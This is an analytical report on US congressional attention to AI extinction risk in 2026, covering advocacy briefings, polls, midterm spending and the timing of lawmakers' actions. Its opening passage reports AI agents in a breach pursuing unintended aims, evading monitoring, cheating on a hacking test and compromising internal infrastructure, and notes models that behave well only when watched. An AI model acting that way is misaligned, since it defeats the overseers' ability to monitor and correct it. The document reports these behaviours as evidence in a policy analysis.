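Kokotajlo gave an argument for how AI self-improvement could lead to loss of control, and the breach supports some parts of it better than others. The breach is good evidence that agents sometimes pursue aims their developers did not intend and try to evade monitoring. It also suggests that human oversight is already struggling, since OpenAI took about a week to learn what its agents had done, and even the independent investigators needed AI to help them analyse the records.

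The breach is not evidence that AI systems will take over AI research, or that progress would then accelerate. Those claims rest on forecasts and on data from inside the companies, such as METR's later findings at Anthropic. The breach also does not show that a misaligned system would pass its aims to the models it helps build.

It is also unclear how far the agents' behaviour would carry over from hacking to research. Agents trying to pass a hacking test have an obvious reason to hack, while an agent designing a training run might have no comparable reason. Kokotajlo himself said that behaviour in tests will soon reveal almost nothing about behaviour in new situations, which is a reason to be careful about generalising from this test. His warning is more troubling when a model behaves well, though, because it may do so only when it detects that it is being watched. The agents in the breach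 misbehaved anyway. Cheating on an evaluation would also be a serious fault in a system used to evaluate its own successor.

The incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure might be better evidence. Companies develop their next models on internal systems, so a swarm of agents with access to them could in principle interfere with that work. Outsiders cannot tell whether these agents could have done so, because OpenAI has not let METR examine the incident.

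The breach alone justifies Kokotajlo's call for disclosure, outside investigation and better containment, even for someone who thinks an intelligence explosion will never happen. His other recommendation, moving computing power away from AI research, makes sense only if his forecast of automation is at least plausible.

Lawmakers' existential worry about AI predated the breach. On 16 April, three months earlier, a House subcommittee's roundtable on AI "took a turn toward the existential", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Min's office. Members also raised fake pornography and chatbots that handle government data.

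Some later incidents led lawmakers to ask for better security rather than return to self-improvement. On 18 November Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to the White House's AI task force about rogue agents that had disrupted banking services and about software flaws found by AI. They asked for faster deployment of defensive tools and for security standards for autonomous agents, as *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reported.

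## How campaign groups and voters reached lawmakers

When dozens of members of Congress reacted to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, some of their offices had already heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Campaigners had been making this argument to British parliamentarians since late 2024 and to congressional staff since mid-2025. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide, has published the most detail about its methods.

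### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI started in Britain with no contacts in Parliament. Its staff wrote to parliamentarians they had never met, followed up until someone answered, and offered a 45-minute briefing. They then asked the lawmaker to sign a public statement and suggest a colleague who might be interested. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez explains that she first looked for members interested in AI, but this was slower and reached fewer people. By May 2026, the staff had helped supporters raise the subject in Parliament through two House of Lords debates and an amendment to a cybersecurity bill.

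The British statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It adds that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement.

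The wording probably helped attract signatures, because signatories attribute the extinction warning to experts instead of asserting it themselves, and they ask for something the government had already promised rather than a ban. The signatures show that these lawmakers are willing to associate themselves publicly with the warning, but not how many expect AI to kill everyone.

Almost all the figures for the campaign come from ControlAI. Some appear in Andrea (2026) and in Ishual's *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026), both written by ControlAI staff, and the group gives later totals on its website, in *Superintelligent AI*. A study by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, also relies on ControlAI's data. Outsiders can check the published names of signatories, but not the number of meetings or what anyone said in them.

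| Date | Where | Briefings | Public supporters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | UK | Over 70 parliamentarians | 1 in 3 of those who had a briefing | García Martínez |
| February 2026 | UK | 140 first briefings, 14 of them with staff only | Over 100 | García Martínez |
| March 2026 | All countries | 279 lawmakers and over 90 US congressional offices | Over 110 in the UK | Andrea |
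| 5 May 2026 | UK | Over 160 meetings | 125 | lgonza |
| August 2026 | US, UK, Canada and Germany | Over 400 lawmakers | Over 125 in the UK, over 30 in Canada | ControlAI |
| 27 November 2026 | Canada | Over 135 lawmakers | Over 40 | Ishual |

García Martínez says growth sped up after the first 40 or 50 supporters, as members began to introduce their colleagues. The campaign passed 100 supporters in about a year, or roughly eight a month, but then added about 25 in the five months to May 2026, or about five a month. Growth may have slowed because the most receptive members signed first, or because staff spent more time on debates and amendments.

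According to lgonza, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees in the United States briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as staff in more than 90 offices, over about nine months. Most of the contact was therefore with aides, who cannot cosponsor a bill but often know more about it than the member does.

Canada is a better test of whether politicians will support a ban. The Canadian statement calls for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, with checks on compliance, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. More than 40 of the roughly 430 members of Canada's two chambers publicly support it, after one employee briefed nearly a third of the members.

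### What lawmakers knew and what persuaded them

García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85% of the British parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used ChatGPT occasionally, for example to help with a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. Many lawmakers were surprised to learn that engineers do not program AI systems to deceive users or resist shutdown, and that experts do not know how to prevent these behaviors.

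American offices were not obviously better informed. García Martínez quotes an advocate, who writes as Mass_Driver, describing a February 2025 meeting with a member of Congress who did not know that people cannot simply look inside a language model and read how it works. Two months later, the director of a district office asked the advocate for material explaining what a data centre is.

Lawmakers responded badly when a young organisation they had never heard of told them that AI might cause extinction. They responded much better when campaigners handed them the one-sentence warning of 2023 with the names of its signatories. Some lawmakers objected that chief executives try to attract investors by exaggerating how powerful their products are. García Martínez answered by pointing to Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and to employees who had given up shares.

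She also looked for explanations that a politician could repeat to constituents. One was that AI is "grown, not built", because developers train a network on data rather than write its abilities line by line. Another compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must first show that they are safe. Members liked newspaper articles and often asked to keep them.

Jargon such as "AGI" or "jailbreaking" confused people, as did hearing scenarios about machines escaping before anyone had explained to them how the machines work. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any unacceptably dangerous project. Others doubted that a state which could not keep videos of suicides off the internet could manage something more powerful. After one member interrupted the explanation to ask what he or she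 could do about the problem, García Martínez began bringing up practical steps earlier.

Relying on famous names is reasonable when a lawmaker has 45 minutes and no technical training. But many of the 125 signatories heard the same case from the same few people, so they did not each assess the evidence independently. If Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are wrong, the signatories probably are too.

### How the campaign compares with others

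lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns that sought public commitments. Four concerned climate policy: Zero Hour, Greenpeace's Climate Vote, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group, which opposed the government's targets. The others were the Conservative Environment Network, the People's Pledge for a referendum on EU membership, the anti-poverty group Results UK, and a pledge on Palestine for local councillors. The authors looked at how many people signed and how fast, how many staff worked on it, and what advantages each campaign started with.

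The study concluded that ControlAI's recruitment was at or near the top of the campaigns compared, although ControlAI had fewer resources and advantages than any of the others. After a meeting, 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the cause signed. The comparison is less favourable to ControlAI if it counts only MPs, who made up about 46 of the 125 signatories. The rest were peers or members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The rates below are calculated from the study's totals.

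| Campaign | Request | All signatories per month | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | 7.8 | 2.9 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | An EU referendum | 7.3 | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 9.8 | 9.8 | 10–20 |

ControlAI recruited MPs at the same pace as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two campaigns. This may be partly because its subject was new, though nobody can say how much difference that made. When ControlAI started, hardly any legislator anywhere had endorsed a warning about extinction from AI. When the People's Pledge began, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Climate campaigners could build on decades of public argument.

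The authors disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI could comment on the draft. They also chose the comparison campaigns, two of which did not recruit parliamentarians. They rated ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment, which is debatable for a statement that asks ministers to keep a promise.

More importantly, the study measures signatures. The Big Ask used a parliamentary motion that takes an MP almost no effort to sign, yet the Climate Change Act followed within three and a half years of the campaign's launch. The study concludes that ControlAI is among the most cost-effective causes for people worried about extinction. That conclusion depends on signatures leading to law and on the law lowering the risk, and the study has no evidence for either.

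### Letters, the Future of Life Institute and paid fellows

ControlAI also gives the public a tool for writing to representatives. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people had used it to send over 160,000 messages to lawmakers in Britain and the United States, Andrea reports. The messages seem to persuade few politicians directly. British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which ControlAI credits with five to ten signatories, or at least a thousand emails for each signatory. García Martínez thinks the messages also made it easier to get meetings.

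Other campaigners reuse ControlAI's material. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* is a telephone script for constituents to ask their House members to support Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's bill. It credits ControlAI with the content. Torres (2026), a volunteer, used material from ControlAI and PauseAI, another campaign group, to make a one-page guide to meeting legislators. The guide promises lessons from more than 140 "congressional briefings", though García Martínez held those briefings in Britain. Groups with a broader interest in corporate power also wrote to Congress. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) demanded an investigation ten days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach.

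The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, relies more on public statements and well-known scientists. In October 2025 it published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. Max Tegmark of the institute briefed senators in September 2026. He and his colleague Anthony Aguirre had already testified at the Canadian hearings that ControlAI says its work brought about. A lawmaker who hears from both organisations and from constituents may therefore be hearing the same argument several times.

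Donors worried about AI risk have also paid for people to work inside Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, places fellows with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of its early money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation that gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He was an early investor in Anthropic.

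Politico reported on the arrangement in October 2023, and critics said the money bought influence. They feared that fellows would push offices to focus on distant catastrophes rather than present harms such as discrimination, and to favour licensing rules that suit the leading companies. Defenders answer that Horizon does not lobby, that each office decides whom to take, and that Congress badly needs the expertise. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also helped fund another group of congressional AI fellows, selected by the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

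The shortage of expertise is real, judging by what Mass_Driver found in congressional offices. But a donor can influence policy without giving anyone instructions, by choosing which kind of expert to pay for. Testing the criticism would require comparing the bills and questions from offices with such fellows to those from similar offices without them.

Campaigners also point out that the industry has far more people lobbying. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to Mass_Driver. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between British ministers and AI companies or their supporters in the 15 months to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is imperfect, because ControlAI concentrated on ordinary members of Parliament and ministers have other reasons to meet large employers. Even so, an imbalance this large makes it hard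 to argue that donors concerned with extinction had drowned out everyone else.

It is uncertain how much any of this contributed to the alarm in Congress. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* quotes Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, who said Coxon's warning was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. A year of briefings had not produced a comparable reaction, though it may have helped some staff understand Coxon's warning.

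### What voters told pollsters

Two-thirds of American voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll from the 3 November 2026 election, cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which four in five Americans wanted to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. Republicans were almost as likely to agree as everyone else. In Britain, ControlAI commissioned a YouGov survey in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that systems are safe before release.

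None of these questions mentions extinction, so someone who fears for a job, or for a child who talks to a chatbot all evening, could give the same answers as someone who fears superintelligence. A survey published by the Future of Life Institute in 2025 came closer to the subject, with 64% of American adults saying that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. But the institute was campaigning for a ban, and few people would object to waiting for proof of safety.

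Estimates also differ on how much AI affected votes. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported that more than half of midterm voters in one national survey called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor. Wiblin, who would like Congress to act, puts AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash against the governing party. Both can be true, because many people asked about a single subject will say it matters even if they care more about the cost of living.

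Concerns about AI's everyday effects and about AI self-improvement call for largely different laws. Cheaper electricity for households, support for displaced workers and age limits on chatbots would not stop a laboratory from having its models design their successors, and a limit on automated AI research might not lower electricity bills. But one concern can lead to another. García Martínez found that sexualised deepfakes made some British parliamentarians doubt existing law and want to learn more about AI in general.

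### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people. Ballotpedia, which tracks elections, also counted votes from earlier in the year and found that voters favoured restrictions in 46 of 47 decided measures (Chen, 2026, *Election results 2026*).

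Many of the measures were narrower than a complete ban. Some applied only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts, and others lasted only 180 days. One community in Kansas placed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

The main local concerns were power, water, noise and land. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in Florida, told Mother Jones that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reported that Ohio voters approved 21 restrictions. It also reported that Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, found that worry about electricity bills and the grid was about equally strong in the state's cities,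 suburbs and farming areas.

Measures tend to reach the ballot in places with organised opposition, so the results are not a random sample of the country. But national polls have found similar views. In a Pew survey, six in ten adults said they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area.

Bernie Sanders used these votes to argue for two much larger measures, a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. In a Senate speech on 2 December, reported by Hindustan Times, he cited the 46 votes out of 47 and a poll in which 81% of Americans said Congress was doing too little to regulate AI. He has also proposed a moratorium on data centres.

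Developers need data centres to train their models, so enough local refusals could make computing power scarcer. But a developer rejected by one town usually goes elsewhere, and people who voted over their water supply were not endorsing Sanders's view of superintelligence. ControlAI declines to support data-centre moratoriums because it does not think they address the risk of extinction.

### AI money in the midterms

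Two networks of political action committees, which raise money to influence elections, fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation. Its donors included OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the investor Joe Lonsdale, and it reported raising $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). Public First supported stricter rules. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit, Public First Action. Dario Amodei also contributed to the network.

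| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress it supported | 48 | 17 |
| Winners among them | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

These totals, from NDTV Profit, make Leading the Future look more successful than it was, because it gave to many candidates in safe seats. The winning candidates Public First supported included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Several Republicans it supported lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Democrats did very well that year, so party probably explains more of this pattern than AI does.

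The two sides competed most directly in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, an architect of the state's RAISE Act, while Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost. In South Carolina, committees on the industry's side spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who also lost. Money evidently did not guarantee a win for either side. Both networks spent far less than Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million on the elections, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

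The industry's committees became more cautious as the year went on. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal records up to late October. According to HR NEWS's summary of the findings, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the two largest networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future said it had focused on primaries because money has more effect there. Sledge's explanation was that the committees had seen how much the public disliked data centres and AI.

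The two networks disagreed mainly over whether a federal law should override state AI laws, a question that also affects children's safety, consumer protection and other matters unrelated to extinction. Both can be accused of buying influence. Anthropic paid for campaigns in favour of rules it would have to follow, and its motives are open to the same doubts as its public warnings. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that a third group, Guardrails Alliance, drew on union members and AI safety researchers. The group spent more than $1 million against two House candidates, both of whom lost. It intends to oppose industry-backed candidates, and Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028, so members of the new Congress can expect their votes on AI to attract money from both sides.

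## What lawmakers believe and what changed their attention

Donors, campaigners and voters give members of Congress reasons to talk about AI whatever the members privately think. Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample of members whether they expect AI to cause human extinction. The evidence about their beliefs comes from surveys of other officials, counts of bills, and members' public statements.

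### Surveys of officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz et al., 2025) provides the best baseline. It reports surveys of 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to the public. Hatz and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials about adopting technologies such as autonomous vehicles.

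Hatz and colleagues asked officials how AI would affect the United States up to 2100, but they asked nothing about extinction or loss of control. The share who expected a negative effect rose from 35% to 55%, and support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about six points, so officials almost certainly became more pessimistic. It is less clear what they feared, because the question did not distinguish between lasting unemployment and a machine takeover.

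Local officials do not write rules for frontier developers, and members of Congress may think differently. Still, the survey shows that pessimism about AI was spreading among American officeholders three years before the alarm of 2026.

The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) describes a later poll, in which 57% of House and Senate aides preferred a mix of federal and state rules to a single set of federal rules. Aides' opinions matter because they draft much of what members introduce, but this result is about who should regulate AI, not how dangerous it is.

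The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, did ask about catastrophe when it surveyed 111 national security practitioners, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. Its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that most of them put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. Most also expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards, as the institute's Mariami Tkeshelashvili explained in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

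Congressional committees call people like these as witnesses, but the group is small. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, also supported the survey. The results came out on 2 September 2026, six days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so his warning cannot explain the answers.

### Counts of bills and statements

Legislative records cover every member, which no survey does. Hatz and colleagues report that federal AI bills rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, citing Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on trends in the field. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, wrote in September of "dozens" of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. The lower number probably reflects a narrower definition of an AI bill rather than less interest from Congress.

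Any such total also mixes very different worries, so a bill on biased hiring software counts as much as a bill on superintelligence. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) sorts active bills under headings such as civil liberties and restrictions on developers.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the words "superintelligence" or "self-improvement" in hearings or bills, and such a count would need careful interpretation. It would include members who ridicule superintelligence as well as those who fear it, and it would miss Nathaniel Moran's remark in 2025 that AI would "conduct its own research and development". Since the autumn of 2026, a speech that mentions superintelligence may also be about ordinary chatbots, because President Trump decided that AI had a branding problem and renamed the technology "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's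 *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

The most ambitious attempt to measure the views of individual members of Congress is *What Washington Says About AGI*, which a contributor to the online forum LessWrong published in January 2026. The contributor had Anthropic's Claude search the web for every member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored members on how seriously they took AGI, how worried they were about existential risk, and how much rivalry with China drove their views. About 20 members, just under 4%, took AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial quotation about AI from 151 others.

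Seven of the 21 lawmakers the contributor names worried only or mainly about losing to China. Some of the other 14 are included on weak evidence. Josh Hawley is included for the sentence "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, for recording a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. The contributor warns that the scores are noisy, though spot checks found few invented quotations.

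Three of the members most concerned about safety have technical backgrounds. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, applied neural networks to particle physics in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's in machine learning at 75. People who understand AI may be more likely to fear it, or they may just talk about it more, so that a search is more likely to find them.

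The analysis is useful mainly because Claude collected the statements before Anthropic's June post, the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation. At that point, some members of both parties took AGI seriously, although most of those with the strongest fears of extinction were Democrats.

### Public statements and private beliefs

A public statement can understate what a member believes, because talk of killer machines invites ridicule, but it can also overstate it. When Bernie Sanders presented his bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September, he said that "candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). He may be sincere, but some candidates who took his advice will have done so because it was good politics.

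Statements are better evidence of what lawmakers believe when making them is politically risky. A Democrat in the minority risked nothing in September 2026 by demanding a law that the Republican Speaker would not schedule. Republicans who called for action, such as Anna Paulina Luna, were contradicting a president of their own party who had called the danger a hoax. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong would say so only anonymously. One anonymous doubter is weak evidence, but it suggests that Democrats were less united than their public statements implied.

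Members also borrow beliefs from witnesses. At the June 2025 House hearing, Jill Tokuda told Mark Beall that his testimony "makes clear" that superintelligence is one of the largest existential threats, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Beall (2025) had claimed in that written statement that Nobel laureates in physics and computer science "speak in unison of existential risk". There is no Nobel Prize in computer science, and leading researchers disagree about the risk. Tokuda's question was serious, but it is better evidence of what she had heard than of what she had concluded.

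The choice of witnesses may explain much of the difference between hearings. Seven weeks earlier, senators heard from Sam Altman and other executives, and the blogger thezvi noticed almost no mention of catastrophic risk in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. A different committee inviting different people is a more likely explanation than Congress changing its mind in seven weeks.

### Four positions

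Don Beyer thinks human extinction is a real prospect. He argued that nobody should ignore the worries of serious scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, even if the chance of extinction is only one in a thousand, because "one in a 1000 happens". A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to eight million deaths, so someone can accept his argument while thinking that extinction is very unlikely. But the same arithmetic would justify worrying about almost any imaginable catastrophe, so the argument needs an independent reason to believe the scientists. It also doesn't show whether to ban the technology, test it or fund research.

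Nathaniel Moran treats loss of control as a security problem that technical work can reduce. He has called for investment in "oversight of automated AI research and development", including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He pointed out that President Trump's AI action plan had identified these needs, which makes the request easier for a Republican to support. Moran wants to be able to inspect and restrain AI systems, but other members can mean something different by control. At a roundtable on 16 April 2026, John McGuire, a Virginia Republican who wants AI systems to obey, worried that they might prevent American forces from taking lethal action because a model had judged it immoral, according to an article on Rep. Min's office website.

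The view that the warnings are exaggerated is the hardest to attribute to a named serving member of Congress. Barbara Comstock called the idea of general AI far-fetched in 2018, and Trump said the warnings were exaggerated in 2026, but she had left Congress and he was never in it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee in Britain once considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated, although it would not rule out a catastrophe. American sceptics may prefer to talk about something else. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, opened what was apparently the April roundtable by praising the industry, and said that one company's automated factories were the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen, Carrier Management (2026) reported.

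Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, believes the danger is real but rivalry with China comes first. He said humankind might have been better off without discovering AI, "but the cat's out of the bag", and the question now was who would win. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if America fell behind China, all other risks would "seem tame by comparison".

Whether an American lead over China makes everyone safer depends on what would cause loss of control. It does if the cause is carelessness, Chinese developers are more careless than American ones, and Americans use the lead to be careful. It helps much less if any sufficiently capable system is likely to escape control. Lawmakers who put competition with China first rarely say which of these they believe.

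Members can hold several of these positions at once. Moran has agreed that machines building their own successors would be a critical red line, and has also said America must win the race. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, told colleagues in April that AI could cure diseases. He also said he did not "have faith in this institution" to regulate it in time and feared that in ten years "the house is on fire".

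### Which events prompted which actions

The following table examines which events could have prompted what members did in 2026. An event must have come before the action, and it is a more plausible cause of a letter or bill if the text deals with the same subject.

| Date | What lawmakers did | What had just happened | Which cause fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | Jim Banks asked officials about loss of control and automated AI research | Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials | Mythos, which he mentioned repeatedly |
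| 5 June | Banks asked agencies to consider AI that improves itself | Trump's executive order on 2 June; Anthropic's post on AI self-improvement the same week | Either; the dates do not separate them |
| 23 July | Lieu and Moran presented their kill-switch bill | OpenAI admitted its role in the breach on 21 July | The breach explains the date, but the text was probably older |
| 29 August | George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan announced a bill to track automated AI research | The employees' letter in July; independent findings on the breach on 26 August | The letter explains the subject, and the breach some of the urgency |
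| 9 September | Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman | The findings on the breach; Coxon's resignation on 8 September | The breach, which their questions were about |
| 9–11 September | Dozens of members called for urgent action | Coxon's resignation; OpenAI's call for national rules | The resignation, which many of them were answering |
| 12 September | Ro Khanna and Lieu challenged Dario Amodei | Amodei's essay the same day | The essay |
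| 15 September | Ten House members asked their leaders to advance pending bills | The findings on the breach; further company disclosures; the essay | The incidents, which they cited |
| 23–24 September | Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence | Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, with an election six weeks away | Sanders's existing views explain the content; several events could explain the date |
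| 4 November | Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause and a ban | Democrats won both chambers the day before | The election explains the date, but she had backed the ban in September |

IAPP's headline, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, attributes Congress's focus on AI to cyberattacks. That fits the letters to OpenAI, the September hearing and the requests for better security, but it does not explain why some members wanted to measure or stop AI self-improvement. Those members learned about self-improvement from people who work on AI, through the employees' letter, published essays and private conversations.

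The dates also rule out some explanations. By 11 September, Sanders had already promised his bill, so Amodei's essay of the following day cannot have prompted it. Tom's Hardware notes that he had been calling for action against AI companies since the year before, so he did not get his basic view from Coxon either. Ansari helped introduce the House version on 24 September, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, so she already supported the idea before her party's victory in November made it more likely to get a hearing.

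Some lawmakers were already concerned before that summer, as shown by the April roundtable, the June 2025 hearing and the federal testing bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The summer's events drew in members who had rarely spoken about AI and gave the others a reason to act.

Two earlier episodes suggest that neither an insider's warning nor a break-in was enough alone to change lawmakers' attention. In September 2024, former employees of OpenAI and Google testified before Blumenthal, but Congress passed no law. In December 2025, senators wrote about a hacking campaign in which Claude did most of the work, but they treated it as a cybersecurity issue. In September 2026, members heard an insider's warning within weeks of learning how agents had behaved without instructions. This comparison is only suggestive, because by 2026 the models had also become more capable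 and an election was close.

Nobody can cleanly separate the causes of the September reaction. In the 18 days from 26 August to 12 September, lawmakers could have read the independent findings on the breach, the survey of national security practitioners, OpenAI's claim to have built an automated research intern, Coxon's post and Amodei's essay. OpenAI also lobbied a number of congressional offices to act on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, according to a Punchbowl News report that IAPP cites. A member who spoke on 13 September might have been responding to any of these, or to a colleague's response to them.

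Comparing dates also makes sudden causes easier to detect than gradual ones, such as a year of briefings by ControlAI or an aide's growing familiarity with the models. A better test would compare offices that ControlAI had briefed before July with similar offices that it had not, and check whether the briefed offices used different arguments or acted sooner. This would require ControlAI to release its records of those meetings.

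Elections can also change a legislature's attention by changing its members. William Lawrence, a newly elected Michigan Democrat, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and called for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). He will add a vote for stricter rules when he takes office in January.

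Many Democrats were already postponing action until the next Congress. Joe Morelle of New York told Solender in September that AI should be one of the party's top priorities in that Congress. Until January, they could promise a law without writing one that could pass. If they still want a law when they control the committees, that will be better evidence of conviction than what they said before the election.

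### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics accept that lawmakers are sincere but think their attention is going to the wrong problem. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues this forcefully, contrasting the lack of evidence for recursive self-improvement with job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power, which people can already observe. It quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who said in November 2025 that "AI is already killing us today" through unemployment, surveillance and disinformation.

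The paper argued that 60 years without recursive self-improvement should make people more sceptical. That argument is somewhat weaker now because METR has since found signs that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. But fully autonomous self-improvement has still not occurred, and a critic could reasonably say that legislators should deal first with harms already affecting people.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing.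 The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment their readers rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those too. Across all groups in the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

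One result from the second experiment did suggest distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (adjusted p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. The evidence against distraction is therefore fairly good for ordinary readers, at least in the minutes after they see a headline.

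The participants were members of the public, however, and a person can worry about two issues more easily than a legislature can make time for them. A committee that spends a morning on superintelligence has one less morning for deepfakes, even if every member cares about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, accepts the finding about individuals but leaves open whether institutions shift their agendas, money and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

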